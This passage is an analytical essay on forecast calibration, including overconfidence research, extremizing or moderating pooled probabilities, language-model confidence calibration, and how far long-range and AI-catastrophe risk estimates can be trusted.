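Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, raised a different objection to the quiz experiments, that the questions themselves might make people look overconfident. They argued that people who don't know an answer rely on cues that usually work. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top soccer league. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people in 1988–89, this choice was correct for 91% of the pairs in which only one city had a team.

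Someone who has learned how reliable the cue is will be 91% confident in such answers, and in a random sample of pairs will be right about 91% of the time. But quiz writers like surprising questions. If they choose too many pairs in which the city without a team is larger, the same person will be wrong more often and look overconfident, though 91% was accurate for German cities as a whole. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that overconfidence would appear, disappear or reverse depending on how researchers selected the questions. They also predicted that people's confidence in single answers would differ systematically from their estimates of how many they had gotten right. Their two experiments supported both predictions.

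Other researchers then found that representative questions reduced or removed overconfidence. Critics replied that those questions were simply easier. They could point to the hard–easy effect, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that overconfidence shrinks and then reverses as questions get easier. Juslin and colleagues list *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) among the later studies that found overconfidence with difficult sets of questions.

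Juslin and colleagues think the hard–easy effect is mostly an artifact. Researchers usually measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. With two possible answers, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so people who get half the questions right can't look underconfident, and people who get them all right can't look overconfident. Luck adds to the effect. Two groups might both be 75% confident and, in the long run, right 75% of the time. If one happens to score 80% on a test and the other 70%, the first looks underconfident by five points and the second overconfident by five, and the test seems to have been harder for the second group.

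Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that the hard–easy effect almost disappeared when they controlled for these two problems. Selected questions still produced different results from representative ones, and difficulty alone couldn't explain the difference. They found very little support for a cognitive bias. A model based on random error reproduced the calibration curve for almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory, with a typical discrepancy of about three percentage points. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* later showed mathematically that all types of judges will exhibit the effect in almost all realistic situations, so it is poor evidence for any particular theory of why people err.

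The objection doesn't account for all overconfidence. Harvey (1997) concluded that some remains even with representative questions. He also complained that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overprecision from overestimating one's own performance and from overrating oneself relative to others. They find that overprecision is the most persistent of the three, and it is also the one at issue in extreme estimates of AI catastrophe.

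Readers who want to apply a correction for overconfidence to other questions need to know whether bias, random error or trick questions caused the original errors. A discount that suits a quiz full of trick questions would be too large for a representative sample of questions, and a discount for random error depends on the average and spread of the particular class of questions. The cause may not matter to readers who only want to know how often a stated 99% is right.

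### Listing reasons against one's own answer

An older experiment suggests that some overconfidence does come from how people think. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. Volunteers answered ten two-choice questions in the usual way. For another ten, they first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rate its strength. Among the 68 whose answers were usable, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on the ordinary questions and by 2.8 points on those with reasons.

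About four of the 6.3 points of improvement came from getting more questions right, and the rest from lower confidence. Of the two changes, only the drop in confidence was statistically significant. Still, merely shading every answer toward 50% could not have increased the number of correct answers.

A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which kind of reason helped. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, which counts against the idea that extra effort alone had helped. Writing only an opposing reason significantly improved calibration. It also lowered average overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points, but that drop could have been chance. Writing one reason of each kind did not significantly improve either measure.

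The volunteers evidently found it hard to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people who had to give an opposing reason, because those 11 had written only or mostly supporting ones.

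## Tests of moving forecasts toward or away from the extremes

Studies of individual people's answers suggest that extreme probabilities need moderating, but the average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Researchers have made such averages more accurate by extremizing them, which means pushing them toward 0% or 100%. These findings are compatible because people can be overconfident given the evidence each of them has, even when their combined evidence justifies a more extreme forecast than their average.

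### One factor, two directions

The usual adjustment multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by a factor a. Written in probabilities, it is:

adjusted p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

A factor above 1 extremizes, a factor below 1 moderates, and a forecast of 50% stays where it is.

Suppose a group's average forecast is 80%, or odds of 4:1. With a = 2.5, the odds become 4 to the power of 2.5, or 32:1, and the forecast rises to 97%. Setting a = 0.5 moderates a forecast instead. If one person says 98%, or 49:1, the odds become the square root of 49, or 7:1, and the forecast falls to 87.5%. For low forecasts, a = 2.5 would lower 20% to 3%, and a = 0.5 would raise 2% to 12.5%.

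Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use a more general version that also adds a constant to the log-odds. The constant corrects forecasters whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low. Guthrie and Franck estimate the factor and the constant from one forecaster's record, whereas most studies of extremizing estimate a factor for a whole group.

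### Why averages are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, were surprised that extremizing helped in their forecasting tournament. Their first explanation was that random errors near 0% or 100% pull an average toward the middle, a compression effect that Juslin and colleagues had already described.

Compression shouldn't affect the median forecast, since errors in either direction are equally likely. But extremizing improved the median too. Baron and colleagues therefore proposed a second reason to extremize, which is that forecasters know they are missing information and keep their forecasts closer to 50%. Someone whose own evidence strongly supports "yes" may say only 60%, because she suspects that other evidence would change her mind. A person who does this can be perfectly calibrated, so it isn't a bias.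 But if many people say 60% and each has different evidence, someone who knew all of it could be far more confident.

An example in Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, shows that whether to extremize depends on whether forecasters have different evidence. Somebody picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the chosen coin come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each gives odds of 2:1, or a probability of 2/3, that the chosen coin is two-headed. If they saw separate flips, their combined evidence supports odds of 4:1, or a probability of 4/5, which amounts to extremizing their average with a = 2. If they saw the same flip, the right answer is still 2/3, and nobody could tell from the two forecasts alone which case applies.

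The example also extends to people who are individually overconfident. Suppose two people each say 90%, or 9:1, on evidence that supports only 75%, or 3:1. Either forecast alone should be moderated to 75% (a = 0.5). But if both started from even odds and have separate evidence, their combined evidence supports 3 × 3 = 9:1, so their average of 90% is already correct. Five such people would have combined evidence worth 243:1, and their average of 90% would be much too low. If all five had the same evidence, their average should be lowered to 75%.

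Individual overconfidence therefore lowers the best factor for a group, while separate evidence raises it. A factor above 1 doesn't show that the members were underconfident, because it may only reflect differences in what they knew.

### Fitted factors and gains in accuracy

Baron and colleagues used data from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,973 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The average question was open for 56 days. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers looked for the factor that gave the best (lowest) Brier score, separately for people who rated themselves more expert and less expert on each question. The last column shows the result of applying each factor to a pooled forecast of 80%.

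| Self-rated expertise | Pooled by | Fitted factor | Brier score before | Brier score after | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 97% |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 92% |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 99% |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 96% |

The pattern fits both reasons. Means needed more extremizing than medians, and forecasts from less expert people, who presumably felt they were missing more information, needed more than those from experts. After the adjustment, the less expert groups scored better than the experts.

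The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers fitted each factor to the same questions they used to score it. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing hurts such forecasts most, though one question in eighty would hardly cancel gains of this size. Leaving out any single question barely changed the factors. For some questions with surprising outcomes, however, the best factor would have been negative, which would turn a forecast of "probably yes" into "probably no". The factors in the table are compromises between these questions and the many that turned out as expected.

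Other tests had similar results. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) got their best results by recalibrating each person's forecasts, then averaging them in log-odds. Compared with a simple average, this method improved the Brier score by 26.7% and gave better forecasts on 86% of the problems. A version that also allowed for differences between forecasters improved the score by 28.2% but beat the simple average on slightly fewer problems (85%). Tailoring the correction to individuals therefore added little to the accuracy of the average.

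*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 experts to develop a method that also averages in log-odds. The method has only one adjustable number, so it is less likely to fit noise in the data. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) applied a more elaborate model to forecasts by over 2,300 experts on 166 political events. The pooled forecasts were well calibrated even on data that the researchers hadn't used to fit the model.

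It is easy to find a factor that would have improved last year's forecasts, so an adjustment needs to be tested on questions that weren't used to choose it. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, did this by setting aside one question at a time, fitting the adjustment to all the others and then applying it to the missing one. The adjusted average did about as well as more complicated methods that also gave more weight to recent forecasts or to forecasters with good records. The benefit was therefore more than hindsight, although all of these questions came from the same series of tournaments.

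### When a pooled forecast should be moderated

Baron and colleagues mention finding cases in later research where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the individual judgments were far too extreme. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) that an average may need moderating even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

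One of their examples can be retold with two loan officers who want to estimate the chance that a new borrower will default. Both start out considering every default rate equally likely, so an officer who has seen n borrowers, d of whom defaulted, should say (d + 1)/(n + 2). The first officer has seen two borrowers, both of whom defaulted, and says 75%. The second has seen one default and one repay, and says 50%. The average of their estimates is 62.5%.

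If those were four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 4/6, or about 67%, so the average should be made more extreme. But suppose the officers had one borrower in common. That borrower must have defaulted, since both of the first officer's did. There were then only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. In that case the average should be moderated, because it counts the shared default twice.

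Lichtendahl and colleagues think that experts often share information because they have similar training or use similar models. The later journal version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, applied their method to several public data sets, where it moderated the average (moved it toward the base rate, which needn't be 50%) in anywhere from 18% to 73% of cases. It did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate than when they all fell on one side. The working paper tested the method on machine-learning forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars, so these percentages may not carry over to human experts. Still, estimates of AI catastrophe run from practically zero to practically certain, and would fall on both sides of almost any base rate.

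Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues help explain when human groups need extremizing. They divide forecasting errors into bias (a systematic tendency to go too high or too low), noise (random scatter) and missing information. They used four years of Good Judgment Project forecasts on questions open for at most 180 days. Simple averaging reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score of untrained individuals by about 0.07. It also increased bias and discarded information, which cancelled about 0.02 of that gain.

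To test the effect of sharing information, researchers assembled crowds of ten from people who had worked alone and people who had worked in the same team. They compared plain averaging with a more sophisticated method that usually moves the combined forecast toward the extremes, because it treats part of the disagreement among forecasters as a sign that they know different things. This method did well with people who had worked alone. When almost everyone came from the same team, it did worse than averaging on a scale similar to log-odds. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so the method was treating disagreement that was mostly noise as information.

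For superforecasters, who also worked together, the differences between methods were small and not statistically significant. Satopää and colleagues conclude that averaging is the best way to combine superforecasters' predictions.

The same concern applies to public platforms such as Metaculus, a forecasting website where people can see the crowd's forecast before they answer. Someone who adjusts her own forecast after seeing the crowd's has already used other people's evidence, and extremizing the new average could count it again. The available test, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. One method extremizes by a factor derived from theory, assuming that each additional forecast adds less than the one before. It beat most of the alternatives and did as well as a constant factor optimized on the data. Extremizing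 evidently still has some benefit when people see each other's numbers, perhaps because they learn much less from a number than from the reasons behind it.

Satopää and colleagues found that forecasters had less separate information to combine when the outcome was further away, and they suggest that people are about equally ignorant of the distant future. Extremizing still helped with longer-range forecasts, made about two months before the outcome, but mainly because the individual forecasts were too close to 50% rather than because forecasters had separate information. Fitting the adjustment to past outcomes could also add noise at that range.

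### Probabilities from language models

Language models also state probabilities, and researchers can question them thousands of times. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. If those figures are taken at face value, multiplying the log-odds of the average confidence by about two-thirds would correct it from 88% to 79%.

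But the direction of the error depended on the test. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the law-school admission test, which they found hard, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which they found easy. Moderating their confidence in every answer would have made their calibration worse on the easy tests.

Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of the questions while keeping the subject the same. They told each model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US actuarial tables. On average, the models gave 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

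Michael and colleagues describe this as overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which is correct if confidence means how well a model expects to do. But both averages were too close to 50%, so extremizing them with a = 2 brings them nearer the truth, turning 34.2% into about 21% and 80.5% into about 94%. In a two-choice quiz, overconfident answers can't be too close to 50%, because being too confident always means being too extreme. With other kinds of questions, knowing that a model or a person is "overconfident" isn't enough to decide whether to moderate the probability or extremize it.

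The correction needed also depends on the model. On the lifespan questions, the five models marketed as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave their answers an average probability of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time. The other six gave an average of 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. A correction factor fitted to those six would make the first five models' probabilities less accurate.

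The wording of the question also affects how overconfident a model appears. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 11 of 12 models stated confidence that exceeded their accuracy on a standard set of tasks, by between 10 and 41 percentage points. When the models rated their ability to do a task instead of their confidence, the gap for the GPT model shrank from 10.8 points to 0.4.

These results come from test questions, not forecasts of world events, so they are only indirect evidence about how to adjust an AI forecaster's probabilities. Models trained on much the same material also share a great deal of information, so by the reasoning of Lichtendahl and colleagues, agreement among them is a weak reason to extremize their pooled forecast.

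### One person's estimate and a panel's median

The factors of 1.78 to 3.08 in the tournament data apply to pooled forecasts. A person would be mistaken to raise her own estimate of AI catastrophe from 90% to 99% after reading about them, because her evidence would not have changed. She would need a record of her past forecasts with known outcomes to find her factor, which could well be below 1.

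Yampolskiy is extremizing, in a sense, when he adds nines to his estimate for other people's reasons. Even if those reasons are separate from his, the coin example supports him only if everyone's estimates are calibrated. If these people have mostly read the same arguments as he has, they are like people who saw the same flip, and their agreement adds little evidence. The same test applies to Narayanan's four billion people who don't believe in doom by 2050. Most of them have presumably never examined the question, so their number is a poor measure of the evidence for their view.

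The choice of factor can matter more than the panelists' disagreements. Suppose a panel's median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is 5%. The factor for self-rated experts' medians, 1.78, would lower it to about 0.5%, and the factor for less expert people, 2.34, would lower it to about 0.1%. A factor of 0.5 would raise it to about 19%. These calculations take 50% as the starting point. If the panelists had started from a base rate of 1%, extremizing would raise the median instead.

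A panel whose members have read the same books and debated each other for months resembles the teams and superforecasters, for whom plain averaging did about as well as anything else. Extremizing the median is easier to justify for specialists who worked separately, say in chip manufacturing, virology and military planning, if each knows something relevant that the others don't. But they would also have to agree roughly on how to combine what they know, and people with very different estimates of AI risk may disagree about that more than about any fact.

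*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that researchers typically choose the factor that would have worked best on past forecasts. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, and even many known outcomes can leave the right factor uncertain. In a case study of hockey forecasts, Guthrie and Franck lowered the required probability that the forecasts were well calibrated from 99% to 95%. This small change let them widen the range of the forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%, which nearly doubles their spread in log-odds.

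Leaving a panel's median alone is also a choice, equivalent to using a factor of 1. That would be right if the panelists' overconfidence canceled out the benefit of their separate evidence, or if they were well calibrated and all knew the same things. The organizers could learn more by asking the same people many questions about AI that will be settled within a year or two, and fitting a factor to their answers. That factor would at least come from the right people, though on questions much easier to check than the original one.

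## Whether these findings apply to a single question decades ahead

A correction based on a panel's short-range AI forecasts would help only if its members make the same kind of mistakes about AI catastrophe. Premise 2 assumes even more, since it applies error rates from quizzes, elections and markets to a question whose answer nobody has been able to check. Studies of long-range forecasts and of AI progress give some reason to doubt confident estimates, but no reason to think they are all wrong in the same direction.

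### When a track record carries over

Suppose someone gave million-to-one odds that each of her claims was true, and 90% were. That rate is a fair guide to her next such claim, as long as nothing about the new claim makes a mistake more or less likely. She must reach the new judgment in a similar way, with similar information, feedback and incentives to be accurate. The new question must also resemble the old ones in what affects its difficulty, such as how far ahead the forecast is, how familiar the subject is, and how often such events happen.

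Like the participants in the 1977 quizzes, people who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe get no feedback, so the poor quiz results are more relevant than the good records of weather forecasters. This is a reason to distrust their estimates, but it doesn't measure how large the errors are.

The base rate is a more serious difference. In a two-choice quiz, someone who knows nothing should say 50%, so 99% is always a strong claim. But if an event happens in one case out of a thousand, someone who knows nothing else about a case should say 0.1% and will be perfectly calibrated. The error rates for quiz statements that people called impossible therefore don't transfer to a low estimate of AI catastrophe, unless catastrophes are about as common as true statements in a quiz. Yampolskiy can't defend his 99.99% this way, because that figure needs strong evidence on almost any view of the base rate.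 Narayanan can't defend "literally zero" this way either, because a low base rate is still above zero.

It is hard to know the base rate for a novel event. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare how well past cases guide different forecasts. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it looks at. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence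 or lose control of it.

People also have motives to shade their public estimates that they wouldn't have when answering a quiz. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Companies that sell AI have an incentive to give low estimates. These motives don't show that an estimate is wrong, but they make public estimates less like the anonymous answers in most calibration studies.

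### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Old predictions offer limited evidence about overconfidence over long horizons. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of past forecasting exercises, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The forecast was fairly close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but it came without a probability, so it can't show whether the forecaster was overconfident. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which reproduces the review's opening, reports that many old forecasts are also too vague to judge, or precise but hard to check.

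The best data come from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) of specialists and other educated forecasters with the scores from always forecasting the base rate.

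| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Specialists | Others | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

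People forecasting 10 and 25 years ahead beat the base-rate rule, even though the rule used frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. For countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% for the others.

These forecasters also seem to have been better calibrated than the experts in Tetlock's main study, where about 15% of the events given little or no chance happened. The calibration part of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, was 0.002 or 0.003 in every group. Zeros made up 65% of all judgments. If that share was similar in each group, at most about 7% of the events rated zero can have happened, because a higher rate would have pushed the calibration figure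 above 0.003. As in the main study, rounding alone could account for up to 5 of those percentage points.

This is encouraging, but Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. The nuclear list included Sweden and Brazil, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Hundreds of forecasts about three countries are much weaker evidence than as many forecasts about different events.

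The average error also depended on the subject. Over 25 years, forecasters overstated the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points and understated the chance of a border change by about 3. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that make their field important, but the proliferation specialists overstated the risk less than the other forecasters.

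Long-range forecasts are also prone to an error that has little to do with overconfidence. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their longer forecasts by less than this formula requires. Someone who carefully estimates AI risk for this decade and then adds a little for the rest of the century may be making the same mistake, unless she has reason to expect the risk to fall.

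The 1997 group also answered a question closer to AI catastrophe: whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave this an average chance of 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25 and 40% within 100. The others gave 13%, 18% and 42%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true annual risk could have been 5%, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is about 28%.

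### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Tetlock is also chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

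| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

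The experts forecast these four outcomes better than the superforecasters did. Because language models improved at all of these tasks together, the outcomes are closer to a single surprise, which would favor the experts' forecasts by about 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

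Participants with good short-range records did not agree about long-range risks. The institute had hoped they would, since that would have been a reason to trust them. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because participants differed little in accuracy and 38 questions are a noisy test of skill. But neither optimists nor pessimists about AI can cite the tournament's accuracy scores in their favor.

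According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in two earlier contests run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, one in 2021 and a follow-up, also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. AI experts did even worse than the forecasters, the reverse of the 2022 result.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and that the previous four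 leading models had already solved three between them.

The panel had a similar experience in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It measures how long a software task can take a human and still be one that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert and median superforecaster expected 3.4 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR credited an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panelists have revised their views only slightly. On a ten-level scale of how important a technology AI will be by 2040, experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average by 0.20 levels, and superforecasters by 0.39.

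People have overestimated the pace of AI progress as well as underestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a historical tendency to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, so the older forecasts were too early. Yudkowsky's 90% for 2005 to 2025 is probably one of them. Participants in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

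Moderating would have corrected only some of these errors. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and halving the log-odds would have raised that to about 13%, which is clearly better. But someone whose median forecast for the price of hydrogen is $4.50 already gives a 50% chance that it will cost more, so moving that probability toward 50% changes nothing. The same is true of the experts who expected 14% on the programming problems. Moving probabilities toward 50% doesn't show whether a median is too high or too low.

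How much faster progress should raise an estimate of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of a catastrophe from superintelligence by then is 0.4%. If rapid progress persuades her to raise the 40% to 80%, her estimate rises only to 0.8%. Someone who agrees with Soares and puts the conditional chance at 99% would go from about 40% to about 79% after the same change. The benchmark results are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but these two people disagree mainly about what happens after it does.

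A later study by the institute found this kind of disagreement among real forecasters. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a project with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the skeptics put the risk from AI by then at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow this gap, but participants expected the best of them to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

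### How many cases it takes to check a small probability

Even if AI catastrophe belonged to a class of similar events, checking a very small probability would take a lot of them. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent cases. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a record of no events:

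p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Observing 300 comparable cases without a catastrophe puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases, and a bound of 0.01% about 30,000. One catastrophe among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Likewise, showing that claims like Yampolskiy's 99.99% deserve that much confidence would take about 30,000 comparable claims without an error.

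The nuclear forecasts show that even decades without an event can be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the years are independent and the annual risk is constant, the 25 years from 1997 to 2022 without a nuclear attack rule out only annual risks above about 11%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable" from forecasters' scores. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%, and so overstates every smaller risk, sometimes enormously. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less heavily.

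That conclusion is too strong, because Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, the luck would largely cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either scoring rule, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A large prediction market has that many. But nobody has 1,000 questions comparable to AI catastrophe, so the objection still holds for forecasts of it.

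Forecasts of human extinction also have a problem that more data can't solve, because anyone alive to check them will find that extinction hasn't happened. Low estimates will therefore always look more accurate than high ones, whatever the risk really was. Catastrophes that leave survivors don't have this problem, which is one more reason for forecasters to say which kind they mean.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

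Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to derive the number from a trusted theory. Astronomers partly do this for asteroids, using the frequency of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and governance. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgment because of her record, but no record covers this kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that after a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, some estimates still differed by a factor of at least 100.

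Their standard is partly political. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't qualify. They don't object to forecasting for research or private decisions, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments. They suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. In a footnote they admit there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Assigning the burden that way may be fair when making laws, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

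The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, research director Ezra Karger argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on their own or other people's forecasts, and that writing the numbers down at least shows where they disagree. Suppose a program costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The program is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it only because the risk is too small is acting as if the chance were below 0.1%, without 3,000 comparable cases to support that estimate. But it might also reject the program because it doubts the program would work or thinks the costs would fall on the wrong people. A decision therefore implies at most a range of probabilities, and only if the government's reasons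 are known.

Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low. So he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of the evidence, but disagrees with them about whether an unreliable number is better than an unstated one.

Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid such judgments entirely either. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. That is a claim about probabilities. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether the policies shouldn't help in that case too.

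## Signs of overprecision in stated AI risk estimates

A single forecast of a one-off event can hardly ever be shown to be miscalibrated, and nobody yet knows the outcome for AI catastrophe. If someone says 5% and the catastrophe never happens, that outcome is consistent with 5%, but also with 0.1% and 40%. Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because all their forecasts would be checked against the same single outcome.

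Estimates of exactly zero are an exception, since no evidence could justify them. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) counted 7 of 163 forecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Six of the seven were superforecasters. He supposes they meant "astronomically low", which is probably right, but a probability of 0 means no chance at all.

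For every other estimate, the evidence of overprecision is indirect. People may still disagree after hearing the same arguments, give different answers when the same question is asked in a different form, revise their estimates in ways they could have foreseen, or give ranges that are too narrow.

### Disagreement after months of discussion

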